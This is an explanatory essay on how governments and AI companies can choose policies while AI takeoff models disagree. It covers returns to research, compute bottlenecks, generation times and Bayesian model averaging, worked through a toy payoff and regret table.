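# Acting on AI takeoff forecasts when the models disagree and cannot be reconciled

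## What has to be decided before anyone knows which takeoff model is right?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems increasingly speed up AI research. It begins when AI automates the coding or research behind new AI systems, and ends when AI far surpasses human experts. Takeoff feeds on itself because AI research is largely computer work, which AI systems keep getting better at, so each better system can help build its successor sooner. Nobody knows how strong this feedback loop is, so estimates of how long takeoff will last range from decades to months or less. The speed of takeoff is separate from its date, since human-level AI could arrive soon and then improve slowly, or arrive late and improve very fast.

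A takeoff model is a set of equations or assumptions that turns inputs such as compute (the processing power for training and running AI) and research effort into a path of AI capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes three views of that path. People who expect a gradual takeoff think AI will help with AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with each improvement reaching the market before the next big one. Going from human-level to far superhuman AI would then take years, and people would have time to watch and adapt. Those who expect a rapid takeoff think AI that can do most AI research could achieve years of progress in months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory before outsiders see any of it. A third group expects persistent bottlenecks,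 because new ideas get harder to find or because hardware, data or theory limit progress. They think a decade or more might separate AI that can fully automate research from superintelligent AI. The three models are called gradual, fast and bottleneck here, and the next section gives their equations.

Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People could not review code that quickly. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If AI did half of a job instantly, the job would still take half as long as before. Anthropic nevertheless considers a stall in AI progress unlikely. It expects compounding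 gains with people still choosing the research directions, and it considers full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, plausible. Much of the evidence for this view comes from Anthropic itself, which sells AI.

### Three ways of not knowing

Suppose a couple want to buy a house and find a damp patch on the bedroom ceiling. If everyone agrees that the roof leaks, the couple only need to find out how much water comes in when it rains. This is parameter uncertainty, which means not knowing the value of a number inside an agreed model. Now suppose one builder blames the roof, another blames a pipe in the loft and a third blames condensation. Better rainfall figures will not help the couple much, because the builders disagree about what causes the damp. This is structural uncertainty, which means not knowing which equations or causal links are right.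 If nobody can agree on how likely each cause is either, the couple face deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the model or the probabilities of its inputs.

Takeoff involves all of these kinds of uncertainty. The results of researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-based model depend most on two parameters, how fast AI takes over research tasks and how many it can eventually take over. Sarma and colleagues rate both as highly uncertain. There is also a structural dispute about whether shortages of hardware or data set a limit that extra AI researchers cannot get around. The uncertainty is also deep. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with the same background, employer and evidence often disagree widely about when advanced AI will come and how dangerous it will be.

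Takeoff forecasts can't be reconciled in a limited sense: the evidence may not come before the decision is due, though it may come later. A couple buying a house can face the same problem. Taking down the ceiling would settle their argument about the damp, but they must sign on Friday and the seller won't let anyone touch it before then. Whoever owns the house in the spring will probably know the answer. Sarma and colleagues make this limited claim, writing that if human-level AI emerges in the late 2020s, the most consequential decisions may fall due before anyone has resolved the main disputes.

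### Decisions that depend on the speed of takeoff

An AI company has to decide how much compute to give to safety research before anyone knows which takeoff model is right. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers during takeoff. Moving compute from customers to safety research doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Moving it from capability research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also delays the benefits and prolongs the stay at each level of risk. Under Gan's baseline assumptions, taking compute from customers and concentrating the safety work early in takeoff lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger at full speed is only 25 percent. These percentages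 follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. A more useful result for a company that has to choose now is that, among the rules with a constant safety share that Gan tested, committing before anyone knew how well safety research works lost little, unless the safety work also advanced capabilities.

Security is another of these decisions. A company has to protect a model against theft and misuse from the day it first has a dangerous capability. Sarma and colleagues point out that a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern well before anyone can buy access to it. A company that expects a gradual takeoff can tighten security in steps as its models improve. If takeoff is fast, it may have to protect a far more dangerous system only months after a tolerable one, so the security equipment and staff have to be in place early.

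Companies also have to decide whether to release a powerful model or keep it for internal use. Keeping it in-house is the more cautious choice for some dangers, such as misuse by customers. But if the company uses the model for AI research, it may be speeding up the feedback loop that drives takeoff, where outsiders can see least. If bottlenecks dominate, withholding the model mostly deprives customers of a good product.

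Governments have to decide how much evaluation capacity to build, meaning people who can test AI systems and have access to them before release. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already do some of this work. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. Governments must also choose what companies have to report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three candidates from September 2026: how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants regular reports on compute, checked by outside auditors. Governments may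 also limit the pace of development, but whether they should depends heavily on how fast AI would improve without limits.

A government can do serious harm by preparing too little or too much. If it prepares too little, it may face dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and everyone will see the failure. If it prepares too much, it may burden small firms with costs that large ones can bear, obstruct open-source work and discourage research that would have succeeded. Those losses are harder to see because nobody can count inventions that were never made. Sarma and colleagues therefore distrust the argument that under-preparing always does more harm, since it can justify almost any amount of precaution. They prefer actions that do reasonably well across many futures, and they note that some policies, such as support for research and training, can continue whatever the timeline. The advice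 is sensible, but it leaves open how well a policy must do across those futures, and what to do when a policy that succeeds in one fails badly in another.

By late 2026, AI companies and the US government already face these decisions. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude leads 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Over the summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier,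 Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation that would include speed limits, although he still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized it as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea of shared measures and wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without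 human oversight" (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI fear that some unreleased models are too unsafe to release (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

### A small decision table

A toy example lets us compare methods for choosing under this kind of disagreement. In it, a government with authority over frontier AI companies chooses among four policies. A policy is a course of action open to a company or government, and it may change when a trigger (an observable threshold fixed in advance) fires. Under Proceed, companies develop AI at whatever pace they choose. Prepare leaves the pace alone and builds the capacity to evaluate AI systems and respond to trouble. Cap limits the pace, and Halt stops frontier development.

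Each column of the table represents one future, meaning one combination of a model structure and parameter values against which the government tests its policies. Each entry is a payoff, which measures how good a policy's outcome is in that future, with higher numbers being better. The numbers are made up to show how the methods work.

| Policy | Bottleneck | Gradual | Fast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
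| Proceed | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Prepare | 90 | 80 | 35 |
| Cap | 65 | 70 | 65 |
| Halt | 30 | 40 | 75 |

If bottlenecks dominate, Proceed is best, because the government gives up no benefits and needs few of the precautions it did not take. Prepare scores 10 points lower there. In a gradual takeoff, the evaluators and response teams are worth having, and Prepare is best with 80. In a fast takeoff they still help, but events move too quickly for them to keep up, and Halt is best with 75. No policy is best under all three models. The government also cannot rule out any policy as plainly inferior, because for any two policies, each beats the other under at least one model. Cap, for example, is never the best policy, but it beats Prepare by 30 points in a fast takeoff.

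The table has only one future for each model, so it ignores the uncertainty in that model's parameters. It also assumes that the government can carry out what it chooses, which is a large assumption for Halt. In Anthropic's view, a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped; one company pausing alone would mainly change who is ahead. Each payoff also combines things that people value differently. An official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast but fill in different numbers because they weigh security against innovation differently.

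The same table shows how much the government loses by choosing the wrong policy. Regret is the payoff of the best policy for a given future minus the payoff of the policy chosen. If the government proceeds and takeoff is fast, it gets 0 instead of the 75 it would have got from Halt, so its regret is 75. If it halts and bottlenecks would have slowed AI anyway, it gets 30 instead of the 100 it would have got from Proceed, so its regret is 70. The same subtraction in every cell gives the following regrets.

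| Policy | Bottleneck | Gradual | Fast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Proceed | 0 | 10 | 75 |
| Prepare | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Cap | 35 | 10 | 10 |
| Halt | 70 | 40 | 0 |

A zero marks the best policy for that future, and no policy has a zero in every column. The government could therefore regret any choice, and it has to choose while experts still disagree about which future it faces.

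## Why do takeoff models disagree, and could data settle it in time?

Nearly all current takeoff models contain the same feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research and that research improves AI, but the modellers disagree about what weakens it. AI companies could settle part of this disagreement within months by publishing figures they already hold. The rest depends on how research progresses at a scale nobody has reached, and it largely determines which column of the decision table applies to a government.

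### Davidson's model and GATE

Most of these models descend from Davidson's 2023 compute-based model, the Full Takeoff Model. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three production functions (formulas for calculating output from inputs), one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Davidson divides AI research into many tasks and estimates how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) AI needs to do a fifth of them, and how much it needs to do them all. As AI takes over tasks, research speeds up and software gets more efficient, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over more tasks.

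With Davidson's own settings, the model gave a date of 2040 for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), which presents a rival model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Sarma and colleagues conclude from Davidson's work that people who expect a gradual takeoff and people who expect a rapid one may disagree less than they think, because in many of the model's runs AI has already transformed the world by the time it reaches human level.

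GATE, from the research group Epoch AI, adds a model of the wider economy to Davidson's approach. AI automates work, output rises, and some of the extra output pays for more chips. With its median settings, GATE predicts general AI in 2034. But AI Futures Project notes that neither GATE nor the Full Takeoff Model is presented by its creators as especially good at modeling the period after AI has fully automated AI research. That period is most of takeoff, and newer models concentrate on it.

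### Returns to research effort

The equation inside most of these models comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to describe how an economy finds new ideas. Applied to AI software, and leaving out a constant, it is:

dS/dt = L^λ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency and L is research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way and duplicate work. The exponent β is above zero, because researchers find the easy ideas first. If L stays fixed, the growth rate of S falls as S rises. Many industries have followed this pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that steady progress has taken ever more researchers in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

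With AI, software can supply the labour. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to S. Substituting S for L turns the right-hand side into S^(1+λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. Modellers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the return to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles.

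Small differences in r can determine whether software progress speeds up or slows down. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of software takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11 percent longer. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Davidson tried to find out whether r is above 1 for AI by comparing the pace of software progress with growth in the number of human researchers working on it. Software had probably grown faster, which puts r above 1. However, the number of researchers is a crude measure of effort, and the comparison comes from a period when people did nearly all the research.

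Davidson and Tom Houlden built a takeoff model on this result in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The model starts when a company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and it holds the company's compute constant from then on. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. Software efficiency had been doubling about every three months, so at the median speed-up the first doubling takes about 11 days. After that, r determines whether the doublings speed up or slow down. Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after reducing λ to account for the fixed compute.

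If r stayed at 1.2, as in the first example above, the ever-shorter doublings would add up to less than six months, after which software would be infinitely efficient. Nobody expects that, so the model has a ceiling somewhere between a million and ten million billion times the starting efficiency, and r falls to zero as software approaches it. The model gives a probability of about 60 percent that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, happen in less than one year, and about 20 percent that more than ten years of progress do.

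Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. The initial speed-up, for example, depends on how it is estimated. Five AI researchers gave an average answer of 5 times when asked directly how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress, but the average was 14 times when they estimated the separate sources of the speed-up.

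### Can labour make up for scarce compute?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A bakery with one oven can hire a thousand bakers and still sell about as many loaves as before, unless the bakers find something to make that doesn't need an oven. Economists describe such cases with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. A simple version for AI research is:

Y = (0.5 L^p + 0.5 K^p)^(1/p)

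Y is research output, L is labour and K is compute for experiments, which stays at 1 here. The number p sets how easily labour can replace compute. The two are complements when p is negative, so a shortage of either limits output, and substitutes when p is positive. The next table shows output for different values of p as labour grows from 1.

| p | Labour at 10 | Labour at 100 | Labour at 1,000 | Highest possible output |
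|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.15 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 13 | 102 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no limit |

A thousandfold increase in labour doubles output if p is −1 and multiplies it by 266 if p is 0.5. If we replace L with Y in Jones's equation and still assume that AI labour grows in proportion to software, one formula can produce all three futures in the decision table, each with different parameter values.

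| Future | Setting | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | p below 0 | Research output hits a ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows |
| Gradual | p at or above 0, r below 1 | AI labour speeds up research, but each doubling takes longer than the last |
| Fast | p at or above 0, r above 1 | Each doubling takes less time than the last, until software nears its limits |

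This is a simplification, because the settings describe where growth is heading, but a government also cares how fast early growth is. With p at −0.15, research output could rise a hundredfold before reaching the ceiling, and people living through it might well call that fast.

The best-known attempt to estimate p from data produced two opposite results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by buying much more compute per researcher, they can easily substitute compute for researchers, but if they hardly responded, they need the two in roughly fixed proportions.

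Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated that labour and compute are strong substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1−p), was 2.58, so p is about 0.61. They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, since an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one. Frontier models had grown so quickly that the cost of an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the CES function above, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies output by about 330 under the raw-compute estimate, but adds nothing at an elasticity of zero unless the number of experiments also rises.

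Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. The frontier version has a serious data problem because figures for research compute were unavailable for most companies and years. They set it at a third of training compute throughout, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This effectively assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed.

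Modellers therefore choose p largely by judgement. Davidson and Houlden assume p = 0. The AI Futures Project prefers about −0.15, partly because p = 0 implies that unlimited compute would give unlimited progress even if the staff never grew. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), finds that implication less absurd and uses p = 0. Kwa also thinks the choice matters little before AI automates nearly all research, because the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 in that period. The table partly supports this. At 10 times the labour, the two values of p give almost the same output, but at 1,000 times, one gives more than twice as much as the other.

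Labour can have bottlenecks of its own, such as code review at Anthropic. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI can improve. Greater efficiency gets more research out of each chip, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks only people can do. If research tasks are complements, greater efficiency alone cannot remove such a bottleneck. Davidson and Houlden start their model after this bottleneck has disappeared.

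### Research taste and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model follows AI from today's coding assistants to superintelligence. In its first stage, AI becomes an Automated Coder, which means that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second, AI catches up with the best human researchers in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI does all the research and keeps improving until it is far better than the best people at nearly every kind of mental work. The central equation is another version of Jones's:

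dS/dt = T × X × S^(1−β)

X is the rate at which the company runs experiments, and T is research taste. X depends on both coding labour and compute, so once compute is scarce, better coding hardly raises it. Taste can keep rising without more chips, because a researcher with better taste learns more from the same number of experiments. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last, even with no extra compute or coding. This happened in 38 percent of simulations with Lifland's settings in AI Futures Project's December 2025 version. In the median case, if only taste were improving, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the last.

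In the other simulations, AI can still reach superintelligence as compute grows. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26 percent chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 43 percent in under three years. Lifland raised these estimates to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the rest of the economy.

The group's forecasts have moved first later, then earlier. Its previous model, published with the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, predicted that coding would be automated three to five years earlier than the December model did. Most of that change came from better modelling, including a correction for diminishing returns to software research, and less came from new evidence. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder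 from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both dates moved because AI systems had been completing longer coding tasks sooner than either forecaster expected.

By summer 2026, AI Futures Project was estimating the date takeoff would start in three ways: from the length of tasks AI can do, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. It found that all three gave similar dates. In the same update, it also added the time needed to train each new AI to its takeoff model, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. New data had mostly changed the estimated start date, while changes to the takeoff model had more effect on the estimated speed.

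Kwa's simpler model, from METR, helps show how much the details matter. It has 8 parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33. One of those 33, which governs whether each doubling of task length gets easier, could by itself move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa leaves it out and uses f, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Under Amdahl's law, research labour then speeds up by a factor of 1/(1−f), which is 100 when AI can do 99 percent of the tasks. In this model, AI never reaches 100 percent and software growth never becomes explosive. The median date for 99 percent automation is still 2032, and by 2035 research output is 300 to 3,000 times today's. Kwa offers it as a model of when AI will automate research, and takeoff could be faster if AI's research taste becomes superhuman. Even so, the result suggests that AI could cause upheaval without explosive software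 growth.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

The equations above treat research as continuous, but an AI company has to design, train and deploy a model before that model can help build the next one. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and argues that takeoff modellers have neglected it.

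Ord proves that capability can pass every finite level in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity, only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. For example, if the first generation takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, infinitely many generations fit into four years. If their improvements add up without limit, a singularity occurs by the end of the fourth year. But if every generation takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so no singularity can occur however large the improvements are.

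A singularity is different from a fast takeoff. In one of Ord's examples, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to capability, which meets both requirements for a singularity. But if the unit is a year, the singularity arrives after about a century. Speeding up research tenfold creates no singularity but still produces a decade of progress each year, which Ord considers dangerous enough.

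Ord doubts that generation times can get close to zero. Rewriting the software around a model takes seconds, but better methods of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, take months, and a new generation of chipmaking machines could take decades. Ord finds it plausible that growth will accelerate while AI shortens the loop, settle at a faster steady rate once the loop cannot get any shorter, and then level off. The training time that the AI Futures Project added in the summer also makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

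The theorem also implies that returns measured over a few months can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because a singularity depends on the whole future course of the loop. If monthly growth in some measure of AI rises from 10 to 20 to 30 percent, that may look like the start of a singularity, but growth that continued in this pattern would never produce one. This limit matters less to a government choosing between the policies in the decision table, which needs to know how much AI will improve over the next few years. Ord accepts that measured returns are some evidence of that.

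### Human and organisational change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will be transformative, will keep improving quickly and may automate AI research. They expect the speed of AI's effects to depend mostly on how fast people and institutions change. They also see AI improving much faster on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones.

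This view has a good deal of historical support. Sarma and colleagues point out that electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, and that researchers in Denmark found little effect of AI chatbots on the labour market through early 2024. Hospitals, courts and factories have rules, liabilities and habits that a better model doesn't remove. Similar constraints apply inside AI companies. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand what the AI has done or check that it is safe, but a company that insisted on human review could not double its software's efficiency every 11 days.

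The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks matters for takeoff too. Coding and training efficiency are easy to check, so AI may improve quickly at the work that speeds up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow capabilities that help with that work from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and the narrow ones could accelerate while the broad ones lag.

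People who expect rapid change reply that competition will push companies to remove human delays, and that sufficiently capable AI could help organisations adopt it. Nobody can test the second claim on today's systems. Slow adoption outside the laboratories would not stop a fast takeoff inside them, which is a harder problem for a government. Sarma and colleagues report that some experts find this combination especially worrying because outsiders would see little of the takeoff. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue more convincingly about when AI will change the economy than about when a company will first have a dangerous system, and the decision table depends on both.

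### What data could settle, and when

Sarma and colleagues trace expert disagreement to three questions: whether today's methods can produce general AI at all, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how quickly it will improve once it reaches human level. Some arguments about the last question are about definitions and can be settled without data. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls it fast if that takes minutes to days and moderate if it takes months to years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Suppose AI doubles economic output in four years, and then one laboratory goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in six months. Bostrom would call this moderate and Christiano would call it slow, even if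 they agreed about what happened. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* uses "takeoff" to mean the moment when AI fully automates AI research, which Kokotajlo's median estimate puts no later than the end of 2028.

The choice of units causes similar trouble. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord adds that an infinite score on METR's measure of task length would mean only that AI never fails at the kind of task tested. Forecasters could clear up most of this confusion by stating what they are measuring.

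Companies could settle other disagreements soon by publishing information, much of which they already have. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord wants them to report their generation times. Real figures for research compute would also replace the guess that Whitfill and Wu had to use.

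Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough estimate without it. In their model, better algorithms affect further discovery both directly and by making AI more capable. Progress sustains its own acceleration if these two effects add up to more than 1. They calculate that this requires each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9 percent, and it seems to be rising.

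That 9 percent relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and such reports can be badly wrong. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. More recent estimates still differ. AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thinks is too low, and an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4 times. Better trials could narrow that range within months. They would not settle the speed of takeoff, because more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace, as Sarma and colleagues caution.

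Research taste is also becoming measurable. In early results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing experiments whose results can be checked, and Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. Taste largely determines takeoff speed in the AI Futures Model, so these results are new evidence about takeoff. They don't show how taste will improve once AI is well beyond the best people.

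Some of the remaining questions can't be answered until takeoff happens. Nobody has seen a thousandfold increase in research labour on a fixed stock of chips, so the value of p at that ratio is an extrapolation, however good the companies' records are. Estimates of how hard new ideas will be to find when software is a million times more efficient, how far software is from its ceiling, and how short a generation can get are also extrapolations. METR's model probably can't be tested on data from before 2025 either, because AI did hardly any AI research then.

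In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he expected little evidence about takeoff speeds within a year, and that arguments over how to model takeoff mattered more for now than the values of its parameters. A year later, modellers have better measurements of taste and a first estimate of the loop's strength, but they still choose p mostly by judgement. If Kokotajlo's median is right, AI will be doing all of AI research in about two years. Companies could publish their figures well before then, but those figures would not show whether the loop speeds up or stalls once people are out of it.

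## What does averaging the models recommend?

A government that cannot find out in time which takeoff model is right can still judge how probable each one is. It can then average how well each policy does across the models, weighting each model by its probability given the data, and choose the policy with the highest average. Statisticians call this way of combining models Bayesian model averaging. Climate scientists average climate models, and US officials averaged three economic models when they put a price on carbon emissions.

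The usual alternative is to pick the most likely model and act as if it were true. In their tutorial *Bayesian model averaging*, Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) warn that this leads to "decisions that are more risky than one thinks they are". Suppose the government gives the bottleneck model a weight of 0.4, the gradual model 0.25 and the fast model 0.35. If it acts on the most likely model, it chooses Proceed, which has an average payoff of 57.5 under those weights, compared with about 68 for Prepare.

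Toby Ord makes the same point about dates in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He reads Kokotajlo's forecast as implying a 28 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive in the current US presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that, and 24 percent later. The next term was the most likely, but a government that planned only for that term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

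### Equal weights

If the government has no reason to favour any model, it might give each a weight of one third. Prepare then averages (90 + 80 + 35) / 3 = 68.3. The next table shows the averages for equal weights and for other weights on the fast model, with the other two models sharing the rest equally.

| Policy | Fast at 0.1 | Fast at 1/3 | Fast at 0.5 | Fast at 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
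| Proceed | 76.5 | 56.7 | 42.5 | 17.0 |
| Prepare | 80.0 | 68.3 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Cap | 67.3 | 66.7 | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Halt | 39.0 | 48.3 | 55.0 | 67.0 |

With equal weights, Prepare has the highest average payoff, but only by 1.7 points. Cap overtakes it once the fast model's weight passes about 0.37, and Halt overtakes Cap at about 0.76. Two officials who put the chance of a fast takeoff at 33 and 40 percent would probably think they agreed, yet they would choose different policies. Their estimates of Cap's average payoff would still be close, because its payoff is between 65 and 70 under every model.

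Averaging also gives the value of knowing the right model in advance. A government that knew would choose Proceed if bottlenecks were coming, Prepare if takeoff would be gradual and Halt if it would be fast, for payoffs of 100, 80 and 75, which average 85. Without that knowledge, its best average is 68.3, from Prepare, so knowing the right model is worth 16.7 points. This is also the average of Prepare's regrets, which are 10, 0 and 40. A government shouldn't give up more than 16.7 points, through spending or delay, to find out which model is right.

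Most of that value comes from learning whether takeoff will be fast. That is worth 13.3 points, even if the government still can't tell a bottleneck from a gradual takeoff. Learning only whether takeoff will be gradual is worth 1.7 points. Imperfect evidence is worth much less than certainty. A test for fast takeoff that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not takeoff will be fast, is worth 5.7 points. After a warning from this test, the fast model's weight is still only two thirds, so the government would choose Cap and not Halt.

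### How a model earns its weight

Equal weights are only a starting point. In Bayesian model averaging, a model gains weight when it gave a high probability to what then happened:

P(M | data) = P(M) × P(data | M) / (the sum of P(M) × P(data | M) over all the models)

P(M) is the prior weight, or how probable model M seemed before the data came in. P(data | M) is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigned to the data in advance, averaged over all the values its parameters might take. The division makes the new weights add up to 1. For each policy, the government multiplies the policy's payoff under each model by that model's new weight and adds up the results. It then chooses the policy with the highest total.

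Suppose the three takeoff models start with equal weights, and the pace of AI software progress then doubles within a year. If the bottleneck model had assigned this a 20 percent chance, the gradual model 30 percent and the fast model 50 percent, their weights become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Prepare now then averages 59.5 and Cap 66.5, so this one observation changes the recommended policy, even though the fast model had assigned it only a 50 percent chance.

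With plenty of data this can work well, and Hoeting and colleagues give examples in which averaging predicted new cases better than a single model did. But the gains can be small. In a liver disease example, 81 percent of the patients averaging placed in the high-risk group died. The figure was 75 percent for a model chosen by a common method and 72 percent for the most probable model. The statistician David Draper, whose comments appeared with the paper, called the result "hardly a rousing victory" and calculated standard errors of 5 to 6 percentage points for these figures.

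The marginal likelihood can also mislead for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter that the data place between −1 and 1. A modeller who knew little about it might have given it a bell-shaped prior with a scale of 10. A scale of 100 would have been just as reasonable and would hardly change the estimate, but it would divide the model's posterior probability by roughly 10, because the wider prior puts more probability on values far from the data. In one of the paper's simulations, the true model was among the candidates, but averaging failed to find it because of the priors on its parameters. Most other methods found it once they had enough data.

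Takeoff models have many parameters that nobody has measured well, such as the substitution parameter p and the ceiling on software efficiency. If modellers widen their ranges to acknowledge this uncertainty, their models may get less weight in the average than those of more confident colleagues.

### What the forecasting record can weigh

Hardly any predictions about the later stages of takeoff have come due, so forecasters have no track record there. The closest substitute is their record on AI progress in general. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of these broader forecasts, including his own, and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were furthest off, along with the general public.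 AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Some forecasts greatly underestimated progress. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

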